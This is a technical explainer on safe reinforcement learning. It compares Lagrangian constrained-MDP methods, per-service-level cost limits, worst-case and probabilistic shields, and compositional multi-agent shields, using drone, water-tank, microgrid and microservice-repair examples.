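where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This is a real guarantee, but a loose one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 140, so a policy trained under a limit of 25 could have a cost of 165. Stooke and colleagues report that simpler Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in a 2019 comparison. Researchers still build on it, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

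### How reliably current methods keep the limit

Recent comparisons use simulated tasks, such as driving a small robot to a goal among hazards. Spoor and colleagues made 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. They tested the automatic multipliers at two limits per task and averaged each result over ten runs. Average cost stayed within the limit in 12 of these 16 cases with the plain multiplier, and in nine with a PID version that omitted the derivative term. On the goal task with a limit of 10, the average cost was 27.5 with the PID version.

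Individual runs vary widely around these averages. On a task with a four-legged robot and a limit of 25, the PID runs averaged 18.6 with a standard deviation of 7.6, so a run one standard deviation above the average would exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods are not designed to enforce a limit strictly, and ask whether engineers should train with a tighter limit than they need.

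Tomilin and colleagues trained agents for 500 million steps, compared with 35 million in that study. They used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The plain multiplier method stayed within the limit in 23 of the 24 cases but earned low rewards. The PID method stayed within it in 19 cases, and subtracting the cost from the reward did so in 12. Longer training may explain part of the plain method's better record. A method passed if its average cost over test episodes was below 25, so single episodes could still exceed the limit. Some methods that passed had also exceeded it during training.

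In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran a stricter test, setting the limit to zero and measuring the share of episodes without any violation. On a hard version of the goal task, CPO and a closely related method had the highest shares, at 86 and 88 percent, but their average rewards were negative. The plain multiplier method reached 47 percent. Wagner and colleagues' proposed method reached 68 percent with a positive reward. They recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed.

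The cap on the multiplier can also determine whether an agent stays within the cost limit. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated drone had more than 13 times the permitted cost when the multiplier was capped at 2, but only 0.23 times the permitted cost when the cap was raised to 5. High reward can be a warning sign too, since a Lagrangian method in the experiments of *CAPSULE* (2026) earned more reward than the other methods by breaking the safety constraints.

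### An average that hides every degraded mission

Even an algorithm that keeps its limit perfectly can leave degraded service unprotected. Suppose degradation strikes 5 percent of missions. Every degraded mission ends in one violation, and no other mission does. At a cost of 1 per violation, the expected cost is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

The policy meets a limit of 0.1 with room to spare, although every degraded mission fails.

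More training will not correct this because the cost is already below the limit. Each update lowers the multiplier until it reaches zero, after which violations carry no penalty. A tighter limit helps only if the engineer knows the fault rate. If faults occur on 5 percent of missions, an overall limit of 0.005 holds violations to 10 percent of degraded missions. If faults occur on only 1 percent, the same limit permits violations on half of them.

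### A separate limit for each service level

The engineer can fix this by adding the service level ℓ to the state and setting a limit for each level:

E[violations at level ℓ | the mission reaches level ℓ] ≤ d_ℓ.

In the example, the expected cost of a degraded mission is 1, which now exceeds a limit of 0.1, so the multiplier for that level rises.

A standard constrained MDP limits ordinary expectations, but multiplying both sides by the probability of reaching the level gives one:

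E[violations at level ℓ] − d_ℓ × Pr(the mission reaches level ℓ) ≤ 0.

The software can implement this by adding 1 to a mission's total for each violation at the level and subtracting d_ℓ when the mission first enters it. Averaged over all missions, the excess in the example is only 0.05 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.045, because most missions never enter the level and contribute nothing. Averaging over the degraded missions alone gives 0.9, so the multiplier responds 20 times faster.

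The agent must not control when it enters a level. If the drone could switch to slow inspection at will, it could do so on many harmless flights and lower the average cost without making the other flights safer. Measured faults should trigger the switch, as they do in the drone's table of levels.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a finer-grained version of the same idea, in which a second neural network outputs a multiplier for each state. The penalty for a violation could then be high near a girder and low in open air. On standard simulated tasks, the method had fewer violations during training than the methods it was compared with. However, the network would have little data for setting the penalty in rarely visited states.

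### What rare faults cost in data

Checking each limit requires data from its own service level. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of degraded missions end in a violation, an engineer needs about 300 degraded missions in a row without one. If 5 percent of missions are degraded, that takes about 6,000 missions in total. For a pair of faults that occurs in one mission in 1,000, it takes about 300,000.

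A simulator can inject faults more often than they occur in real service. If half of the simulated missions are degraded, 600 missions are enough, and the limits for each level remain valid because each average covers only one level. To correct the rewards, each degraded mission should count 0.1 times (0.05/0.5) and each healthy one 1.9 times (0.95/0.5). Otherwise, the agent will prepare for faults far more than their real frequency justifies. The result also depends on how well the simulated faults match real ones, which only data from the real machine can show.

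The averaging problem can also occur within a single level. Suppose 95 percent of the drone's entries to slow inspection come from brief reflections and 5 percent from a worn motor. The drone could then meet the limit for the whole level even if it failed every time the motor was worn. A fault that can destroy the drone therefore needs its own limit, which requires separate data on that fault.

### Separate risk limits in automated software repair

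Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, applied a constrained MDP to handling faults in microservice systems, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another over a network. After a fault, the agent can choose a repair such as restarting a database, pass the incident to an engineer, wait for more evidence or do nothing. A resolved incident earns a reward of 1, and a repair that fails or makes matters worse has a cost of 1. The limit on the rate of these failed or harmful repairs was 0.10.

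Trying out repairs on a live system is dangerous, so Dai and colleagues trained the agent on records. They injected 11 kinds of fault into a test application with 41 services and collected 8,320 decisions. Training uses a single cost and a single multiplier. In operation, a filter adds three separate limits that every proposed repair must meet:

- Blast radius is the estimated share of services that the repair would disturb.
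- Irreversibility is one minus the estimated probability that engineers could undo the repair.
- Uncertainty is the disagreement among five models that predict the outcome.

Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70 percent chance of success. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a 25 percent chance of reversal, compared with 0.10 and 98 percent for clearing the cache. A score based only on success would be the same for both.

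If a repair passes the filter, a learned gate determines whether to carry it out or escalate the incident to a person, based on how busy the engineers are, how critical the service is and how certain the diagnosis is. In one incident on a payment service, the filter rejected a restart because its irreversibility of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. The agent drained the connections instead, which solved the problem in 52 seconds.

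| Method | Success rate | Harm rate | Incidents escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of repairs | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 0.724 | 0.214 | 0% |
| Constrained MDP with a single cost | 0.771 | 0.142 | 22.1% |
| CPO with a single cost | 0.776 | 0.132 | 28.4% |
| Full system with a fixed escalation threshold | 0.779 | 0.124 | 43.8% |
| Full system without the risk filter | 0.731 | 0.201 | 3.8% |
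| Full system | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% |

The full system did best on success and harm. It still did better than the single-cost method when both escalated about 34 percent of incidents, with a harm rate of 0.114 compared with 0.145. However, it exceeded its harm limit of 0.10, and it also exceeded a limit of 0.05, with a harm rate of 0.078. Dai and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. Their argument requires the training records to cover the situations that arise in operation, which nobody can verify.

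The success rate also includes incidents that people fixed after an escalation. If the harm rate is a share of all decisions, at least 17.6 percent of the agent's own repairs went wrong (0.112/0.635), about the same share as with the fixed list. Most of the improvement would then come from handing incidents to people.

The gate escalates fewer incidents to people as they get busier. At a load of 0.8 it escalated 2.8 percent of incidents, compared with 7.2 percent for a fixed threshold. This could prevent a backlog like the one that delayed Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. But it also leaves the agent to act alone when many things may be failing at once. The experiments did not test that situation, because they injected faults into only one service at a time.

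### When to limit an average

A limit on average cost suits costs that add up, such as motor wear, electricity bills and passenger discomfort, where a saving on one mission makes up for an excess on another. For example, a taxi company can accept a few rough rides if most are smooth.

Energy use needs more care because a limit on the average lets some drone flights exceed it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate a cumulative limit with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out, and Wagner and colleagues use a similar robot as an example of a soft constraint. Limiting average energy use can control the electricity bill, but a drone crashes if its battery runs out in mid-air, so it must keep its landing reserve on every flight.

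A limit on average cost is unsuitable when one violation can kill someone or destroy the machine, or when violations cluster in rare conditions. A limit on probability can miss such clusters too. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives this limit as Pr(total cost ≤ b) ≥ η. In the 5 percent example, the probability of a mission without a violation is 0.95, so setting η to 0.99 would expose the failures, but setting it to 0.95 would not. This limit, too, should therefore apply to each service level separately. For catastrophic harm, the engineer needs a component that checks every action against a risk budget or, if the component is a shield, against the worst case.

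### Why a blocked agent still benefits

Constrained training can help even when a shield blocks unsafe actions, because it teaches the agent to propose fewer of them. Suppose 1 percent of the drone's 10,000 proposals per flight are unsafe, and errors in the shield's model let through one unsafe proposal in 10,000. An unsafe action then gets through about once in 100 flights. If training cuts unsafe proposals to 0.1 percent, this happens about once in 1,000 flights, and the shield interrupts the inspection 10 times per flight instead of 100. The calculation assumes that training removes the proposals the shield misses as readily as those it catches, which is doubtful if the training and the shield's model depend on the same flawed simulator.

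There is little direct evidence that this training helps. In Dai and colleagues' system, the harm rate rose from 0.112 to 0.201 without the filter, although they say the filter rejects only repairs that training has already made unlikely. Part of the increase probably came from fewer escalations, since the system escalates or waits when no repair passes the filter. But the trained agent must still have been choosing many harmful repairs.

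The benefit also depends on what counts as a cost during training. If the shield is active and only actual violations count, the measured cost stays near zero, the multiplier falls to zero, and training no longer discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions. The engineer should therefore assign a cost to every proposal that the shield blocks.

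## Block actions that could lead to a violation in the worst case

A shield blocks every action after which the modelled surroundings could force a violation, whereas a limit on average harm still allows some harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for a learning agent from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the surroundings. The computation doesn't depend on the agent's neural network, so an engineer can retrain the agent without changing the shield.

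### The requirement, the abstraction and the game

The requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and has a valve on its inlet. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which is G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing it is:

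G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The method works only for safety properties, which are rules that can be broken only in ways that become certain after a finite number of steps. "The drone returns within 20 minutes" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually returns" is not, because a drone that is still out may yet come back. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can sometimes secure such a goal indirectly, by keeping the drone out of states from which it can't return, such as having a flat battery, and relying on the agent to try to return at some point.

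The simplified model, or abstraction, is a finite list of what can happen after each action, without probabilities. In the tank's abstraction, an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. An abstraction can be coarse, but it must include everything the real system can do. If the outflow reached 1.5 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer hold.

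Software then combines the requirement and the abstraction into a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent. Solving the game gives the safe set, the states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does.

The tank's shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. At 94 litres, this could fill the tank to its limit. A rule that checked only the present level would allow the valve to open.

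### The safe set for a drone's battery

Suppose the bridge drone is k cells from its base and has b units of battery left. In each step it moves one cell outward, moves one cell back or hovers. Each step uses 1 unit, or 2 in a gust. If a step needs more energy than the battery holds, the drone comes down before completing it. The battery must never run out away from base, written formally as G(k > 0 → b > 0).

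The algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy this requirement. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing. Near the base, the passes remove these battery levels:

| Cells from base | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | 2 or more |
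| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | 4 or more |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 or more |

For example, a drone two cells out with 3 units could fly one cell back in a gust and have 1 unit left. Pass 1 has already removed that state, and hovering or flying outward is no better, so pass 2 removes the drone's current state too. The pattern continues at greater distances, so the safe set is b ≥ 2k.

The software then goes through the safe set once more and records which actions are certain to stay inside it. For a drone three cells out with 9 units, the results are:

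| Action | State after a gust | Battery needed there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move outward | 4 cells out, 7 units | 8 | Blocked |
| Hover | 3 cells out, 7 units | 6 | Allowed |
| Return | 2 cells out, 7 units | 4 | Allowed |

In calm air the drone would reach the fourth cell with 8 units, which is enough. The shield blocks the move anyway, because a gust is possible. If the drone keeps hovering, the shield will eventually allow only the return flight.

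### Minimal interference

A shield that kept the drone on the ground would also satisfy the requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a second condition, minimal interference. The shield may block an action only if, according to the abstraction, the environment could then force a violation.

They prove that their shields meet this condition. For any blocked action, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and all observations so far, and that gives every outcome in the abstraction a nonzero probability. In this MDP, the blocked action carries some chance of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety in every system the abstraction describes.

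A shield's interference is minimal only for the abstraction it is built from. If the bridge shelters the cells near the base from gusts but the abstraction omits this, the shield still reserves 2 units for each of those cells. An engineer who finds a shield too restrictive has to refine the abstraction.

Rare events can also make a shield very restrictive. With 40 units of battery, the drone can go 20 cells from base. If the abstraction includes a gust that drains 5 units per step, the limit drops to eight cells, even if such a gust occurs once in ten years. Where that is too restrictive, engineers limit the probability of harm instead.

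### Offering safe actions or correcting the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. For the drone three cells out with 9 units, the list is "hover" and "return". A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice, for instance by changing "move outward" to "hover".

With a pre-shield, the agent in effect learns in an MDP with fewer actions. It never tries an unsafe action, but it still chooses among the safe ones. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, called a mask. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have masked versions, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization.

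A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. But it complicates learning, because the agent proposes one action and the reward results from another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to handle this:

- The software gives the blocked action a penalty. The agent learns to avoid it without ever committing the violation.
- The software credits the blocked action with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent may then go on proposing unsafe actions, since each one turns into a safe one.

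Neither method ensures that the final policy is safe on its own, so the shield has to stay active after training.

Corrections can also slow exploration. The agent can reduce this problem by ranking several actions, so the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

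Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with either kind of shield if the shield's rules stay fixed during training and the agent can observe any memory the shield uses, such as how long a valve has been open. A shield that switches to a new safe set after a fault violates the first condition. Including the fault in the state fixes this, because a single unchanging shield can then cover both normal and degraded service.

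A pre-shield is usually the better choice for training if an algorithm that supports action masking is available. In operation, it works only if the agent's software chooses from the list of allowed actions, so a post-shield between the agent and the motors is a sensible extra check.

### From early experiments to current tools

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. The grid-world, car and tank shields each took at most about two seconds to compute. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. All the tasks were small and simulated, and the abstractions of the grid worlds were exact.

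For years, few reinforcement-learning researchers used shields, partly because shielding software was hard to connect to their own. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes both kinds of shield and attaches them to standard training environments. The user supplies a model, a requirement and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. An error in this function would make the shield look up the wrong state, so an assessor should examine the function as closely as the model.

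In one demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent on patrol. The shield was computed as if the opponent were actively hunting the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

### When a fault leaves no safe action

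Now suppose a motor fault raises the drone's maximum consumption to 3 units per step. The same calculation gives a new safe set, b ≥ 3k. A drone three cells out with 8 units was safe before the fault, when it needed 6, but it now needs 9. Even if it turns back at once, in the worst case it will be two cells out with 5 units when it needs 6. Hovering or flying outward could leave it even further short, so it has no safe action.

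The three actions are still not equally bad. A drone that returns at once runs out of power only if all three steps use the full 3 units. Hovering first would waste energy that the return flight may need. The game cannot capture this difference because it tracks only whether the environment can force a violation.

TempestPy's pre-shield responds to such a state by allowing the actions with the lowest risk. This helps if the model contains probabilities. Without them, every action in this state has a risk of 1, so the shield allows them all, including flying further out. The engineer therefore has to specify what the drone should do. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing. Carrying a larger reserve during full service is better still, so that the drone is inside the new safe set when the fault occurs.

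All this assumes that the shield has been recomputed for the fault. Suppose instead that the abstraction still has a maximum battery drop of 2 units per step, and the battery drops by 3. Alshiekh and colleagues count any observation that contradicts the abstraction as a permanent win for the agent, because they reason that a shield only has to work in surroundings that match its abstraction. But every action counts as safe once the agent has won, so the shield stops blocking actions as soon as the drone's behaviour shows that the model is wrong.

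Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. It is the wrong choice for a machine that has to survive faults, but it is easy to change. The software already detects when readings contradict the model, so it can raise an alarm and switch to a lower service level. Some faults never trigger this alarm because the readings still fit the model, as when a battery gauge always reads 2 units too high.

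### Splitting the operating rules of a microgrid

The drone has one rule, but industrial equipment may have dozens, and a single shield for all of them is hard to design and audit. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among smaller shields. The paper simulates a village off the main grid that gets its power from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. The agent has to save fuel without wearing out the battery.

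Each shielded controller unit enforces the rules for one device or group of devices. The turbine has a unit too, but no rules of its own.

| Unit | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Battery | Charge between 10 and 90 percent, or down to 5 percent in an emergency |
| Each generator | 3-minute warm-up, 5-minute cool-down and at least 30 minutes of running time; output of 120 to 400 kW, or 440 kW in an emergency; 48-hour average of at most 70 percent of nominal capacity |
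| Both generators | Fixed starting order; equal percentage of capacity when both run normally |
| Whole microgrid | Supply equal to demand at every step; wind power before fuel |

Every minute, the agent decides whether to start or stop a generator and how fast to charge or discharge the battery. The top unit turns these choices into commands for the units below it, which correct any command that breaks their rules. Each unit contains a digital twin, a simulation of the equipment that unit controls. The twin includes the lower units' shields, so the top unit can predict how they will change a command before sending it.

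The hardest rule to keep is the balance between supply and demand, because a generator that has just stopped can be unavailable for up to eight minutes while it cools down and warms up again. Before accepting a start or stop command, the top unit therefore simulates the next nine minutes twice, with the generators starting as soon as they can:

- In one simulation, demand rises and wind falls at their fastest historical rates while the battery discharges at full power. The equipment may use its emergency reserves.
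- In the other, demand and wind stay constant, and the reserves are off limits.

If either simulation predicts a shortage, the unit replaces the command with the closest one that avoids it. The agent uses weather and demand forecasts to plan, but the shield does not use them, so a poor forecast can waste fuel without weakening the guarantee.

The shield applies worst-case reasoning without a precomputed safe set. At each step, it checks one recovery plan against one pessimistic future, which takes less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor. The guarantee requires accurate digital twins and correct shields in every unit. It also requires that demand and wind never change faster than they have in the past.

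Nekoei and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated days, using demand and wind data from real microgrids. The agent used 24 percent less fuel than a control policy now in industrial use, with similar battery wear, and broke no rules. An agent that chose its actions at random performed poorly but also broke no rules, which is good evidence that compliance did not depend on what the agent had learned. The guarantee rests mainly on the worst-case argument, because 100 simulated days without a violation are not enough to rule out one every month or so.

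Without the nine-minute check, an agent trained with penalties for shortages used more fuel than the shielded agent and still sometimes failed to meet demand. A Lagrangian version avoided shortages but also used more fuel.

Training the agent to propose fewer unsafe actions by penalizing each shield intervention also worsened its performance, because it kept the generators running longer to avoid the penalty. A limit on blocked proposals might reduce performance less than a fixed penalty, since the limit's multiplier can fall to zero once the agent stays within it, but Nekoei and colleagues did not test one.

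Neither simulation includes a generator failure. Suppose one generator fails at the peak demand of 540 kW when there is no wind. If the other is already running, it can supply 440 kW, and the battery has to cover the remaining 100 kW. A battery at 10 percent charge can deliver about 32 kWh before it reaches its emergency minimum, enough for 19 minutes. To extend the guarantee to this fault, an engineer would have to add it to the worst-case simulation. The shield would then hold more energy in reserve, which would probably reduce the fuel saving.

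### Why the computation grows so fast

The time needed to solve a safety game is proportional to the number of states, which multiplies with every variable added. A model of the drone with 50 distances, 100 battery levels, 10 speeds and 3 motor conditions has 150,000 states, which is manageable. Two such drones have 22.5 billion joint states, and three have more than 3 quadrillion. Each further fault in the model doubles the number. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the most advanced methods can handle billions of states. TempestPy can handle fewer because it stores every state individually.

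The size of the game also depends on the requirement. Alechina and Logan point out that it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. This is the worst case, and simple rules such as "the battery never runs out away from base" add almost nothing to the size. Keeping formulas short matters most for rules about sequences and waiting times.

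Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out variables that do not affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues give temperature and the drone's destination as examples. But temperature affects how much energy a battery can deliver, so it would belong in a model of the return flight in winter.

### Separate shields for many agents

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid the joint model by computing a small shield for each agent. Their main example is a line of cars in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them.

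Computing each shield in isolation fails because no shield exists for car 2. Car 2 can brake for car 3, but it cannot stop car 1 from hitting it from behind. A collision would bring car 2 to a standstill, and it could no longer control its distance from car 3.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning. Car 1's shield guarantees that car 1 will never hit car 2. The software then computes car 2's shield on the assumption that this guarantee holds. Car 3's shield relies on the guarantees of cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line. Because each shield relies only on the guarantees of the cars behind it, the argument is not circular. The cars do not need to communicate on the road, since the shields already determine which car is responsible for which gap.

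Computing separate shields is much faster than computing a joint one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, one of which the agents did not control. They stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 percent done, and at that pace the job would have taken more than two weeks. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

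The shielded cars had no violations in testing. The best unshielded policy kept the cars closer together, which was the aim of the task, but it did so by risking a crash.

Someone still has to choose the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call this an art. Their second example is a chemical plant with ten connected storage tanks. The original requirement was that no tank overflow and that the two tanks supplying customers never run empty. Those two cannot be kept from running empty if the tanks that feed them run dry, so Brorholt and colleagues required that no tank ever run empty. The shields then took less than a second to compute, but the new rule also restricts eight tanks that were originally allowed to run empty.

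A fault in one car can also break a chain of guarantees. If the rearmost car's brakes weaken, its guarantee may become false, and the proof for every car ahead depends on that guarantee. The engineer can compute the shields for the weakest braking the cars may have, but the cars must then always keep larger gaps. Otherwise, the faulty car has to leave the line before its guarantee fails.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, addresses a different problem, which is that a joint shield fails when the agents lose their radio link. Such a shield normally requires the agents to communicate, because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what another does. For example, if two drones are on either side of an empty cell, either may enter it, but not both.

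Their algorithm splits a joint shield into one for each agent. For every state, it picks one safe combination of actions. It then tries adding other actions for each agent, and keeps an action only if it is safe with everything the other agents are allowed to do. The agents must also be able to work out the shield's next state from their own observations. This gives one of the two drones right of way and makes the other wait.

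Splitting a joint shield takes away little of the agents' freedom to act. In grid worlds with two agents, the joint shield allowed an average of 23.30 combinations of actions per state, and the split shields allowed 22.07. The agents had no collisions with either version and usually performed about equally well with both. Splitting the shield took less than 30 seconds.

The method removes the need for communication, but it still requires computing a joint shield first, and that shield's size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Even for two agents on a grid, the joint shield had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and states that could not occur. They also wrote several versions of their abstractions, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

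## Block actions whose probability of harm is too high

A worst-case shield treats a rare gust of wind the same as a common one, so it can leave an agent in a random environment with no permitted action. A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if the chance of later harm exceeds a threshold.

### When the worst case forbids everything

Suppose the bridge drone is a few cells from a girder. In each step it can approach by one cell, hold its position or retreat by one cell. In 1 percent of steps, a gust also blows it two cells towards the girder.

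A worst-case analysis must allow for a gust at every step. Even a drone that always retreated would then move one cell closer to the girder per step and eventually hit it, whatever distance it started from. The worst-case safe set is therefore empty, and a shield based on it would have to keep the drone on the ground. But if gusts occur in only 1 percent of steps, a drone that retreats from three cells away has about a one in a million chance of ever hitting the girder.

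### The risk of an action

Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′ onwards. To find v, the software starts with 1 for every unsafe state and 0 for every other state. It then repeatedly replaces the value of each other state with the lowest risk among its actions, until the values settle. This requires known transition probabilities. For the drone, the risks are:

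| Cells from girder | Approach | Hold | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |

With a threshold of 0.001, the shield allows every action at four cells, "hold" and "retreat" at three, and only "retreat" at two. At one cell, every action's probability of harm exceeds the threshold.

The computed values rise towards the true risk, so software that stops early underestimates it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses algorithms that compute an upper bound on the risk.

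Software can also underestimate risk by looking too few steps ahead. A drone with a nearly flat battery is in no danger over the next 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds, but it may already be unable to reach its landing site. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal every unsafe action. Its example is a submarine that fails to surface and runs out of oxygen within a known time. For the drone, the horizon must cover at least the flight to the landing site.

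### Absolute and relative thresholds

The threshold of 0.001 is absolute because it is the same in every state. A relative threshold depends on the risk of the safest available action. For example, a shield might allow any action with up to ten times that risk.

A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, but it can be strict where risk is low and lenient where it is high. At four cells, the shield would block "hold", which has a one-in-a-million risk, because retreating is about 100 times safer. At one cell, it would allow "hold", which has a 2 percent risk, because that is only twice the risk of retreating.

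The shield blocks any action more than ten times as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action has no risk, it blocks every action that has some. An additive version avoids this by allowing a fixed amount of risk above the minimum. Neither version limits the total risk of a mission.

### A limit on each action is not a limit on the mission

If an agent makes 100 decisions, each with an independent 0.005 risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. To keep the risk for the whole mission below 0.01, divided equally among the decisions, each decision can have a risk of only about 0.0001. The bridge drone makes 10,000 decisions per flight, so its limit is about 0.000001 per decision.

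Even if the shield allows only low-risk actions, the chance of a collision over a whole flight can be high, because each action's risk is calculated as if the drone will behave as safely as possible afterwards. "Hold" at three cells from the girder has a risk of 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold of 0.001, so the shield allows it. But a drone taking photographs will hold again at the next step, and the shield will allow it again. If the drone hovers there for a whole flight, backing away to three cells after each gust, its chance of hitting the girder is about 63 percent.

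### What a shield can guarantee for a whole mission

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the mission limit and never interfere with an agent that already stays within it. A worst-case shield does both when the limit is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no shield that does both.

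The proof uses an MDP with only five states. As a drone example, suppose the wind is easterly on half of all missions and westerly on the other half. In either wind, the drone can take a detour that never ends in a crash or a shortcut that always does. The limit on the probability of a crash per mission is 0.5. An agent that takes the shortcut in only one of the two winds, whichever it is, meets the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always crashes.

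On a day with an east wind, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in a west wind. If it allows the shortcut in both winds, the crash probability can reach 1, but blocking the shortcut in either wind interferes with an agent that met the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that give up part of the ideal:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever chance did not take it. It adds up the extra risk along the actual path and permits only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. It never interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but it does not guarantee the limit.
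- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It guarantees the limit but is very restrictive.
- A constructed shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded choices one by one, and permits each if the most dangerous combination of permitted choices still meets the limit. This guarantees the limit too.

In the wind example, a constructed shield would permit whichever shortcut came first in the records and reject the other. With more data, the shield approaches a "saturated" one, which cannot permit any more policies without breaking the limit.

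The records can come from old logs (offline) or from the missions the shield is currently protecting (online). An online shield must permit new choices only after a mission ends. If it updated mid-flight, it would permit the shortcut in whichever wind was blowing that day, so a drone that started each mission with the original shield would always crash.

The next table gives results for a simulated delivery drone. Its agent ignores safety and has a crash probability of 0.24 without a shield. The percentages are the shares of the agent's choices that each shield allowed.

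| Shield | Guarantees the limit? | Crash probability and choices allowed, limit 0.05 | Crash probability and choices allowed, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Yes | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.000, 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.000, 20.7% |
| Constructed, ignores history | Yes | 0.000, 20.8% | 0.054, 23.9% |
| Constructed online | Yes | 0.049, 25.4% | 0.160, 53.8% |
| Constructed offline | Yes | 0.050, 25.9% | 0.200, 65.6% |
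| Relative, additive | No | 0.001, 21.1% | 0.240, 100% |
| Optimistic | No | 0.234, 81.3% | 0.242, 100% |

The relative shield was almost as strict as the worst-case shield at one limit and did nothing at the other. In many tests it switched between these extremes, which makes it hard to tune. The constructed shields used the permitted risk much better, but even the best one blocked a third of the agent's choices at a limit of 0.2.

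Shields also restrict agents that are already safe. A more cautious agent on the same task had a crash probability of 0.014 without a shield, so it needed none to meet a limit of 0.05. With that limit, the offline shield still blocked 14.5 percent of its choices, and the worst-case shield blocked 44.6 percent.

The constructed shields also need data and computing time. Heck and colleagues built the offline shields from a million recorded steps, although in most cases 40,000 steps worked nearly as well. On the delivery task, the online shield handled about 2,200 decisions a second in 10-step missions, but only 300 in 200-step missions. A bridge flight is 50 times longer than the 200-step missions, so an engineer would have to test the shield's speed again at that length.

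### Sharing out a risk budget

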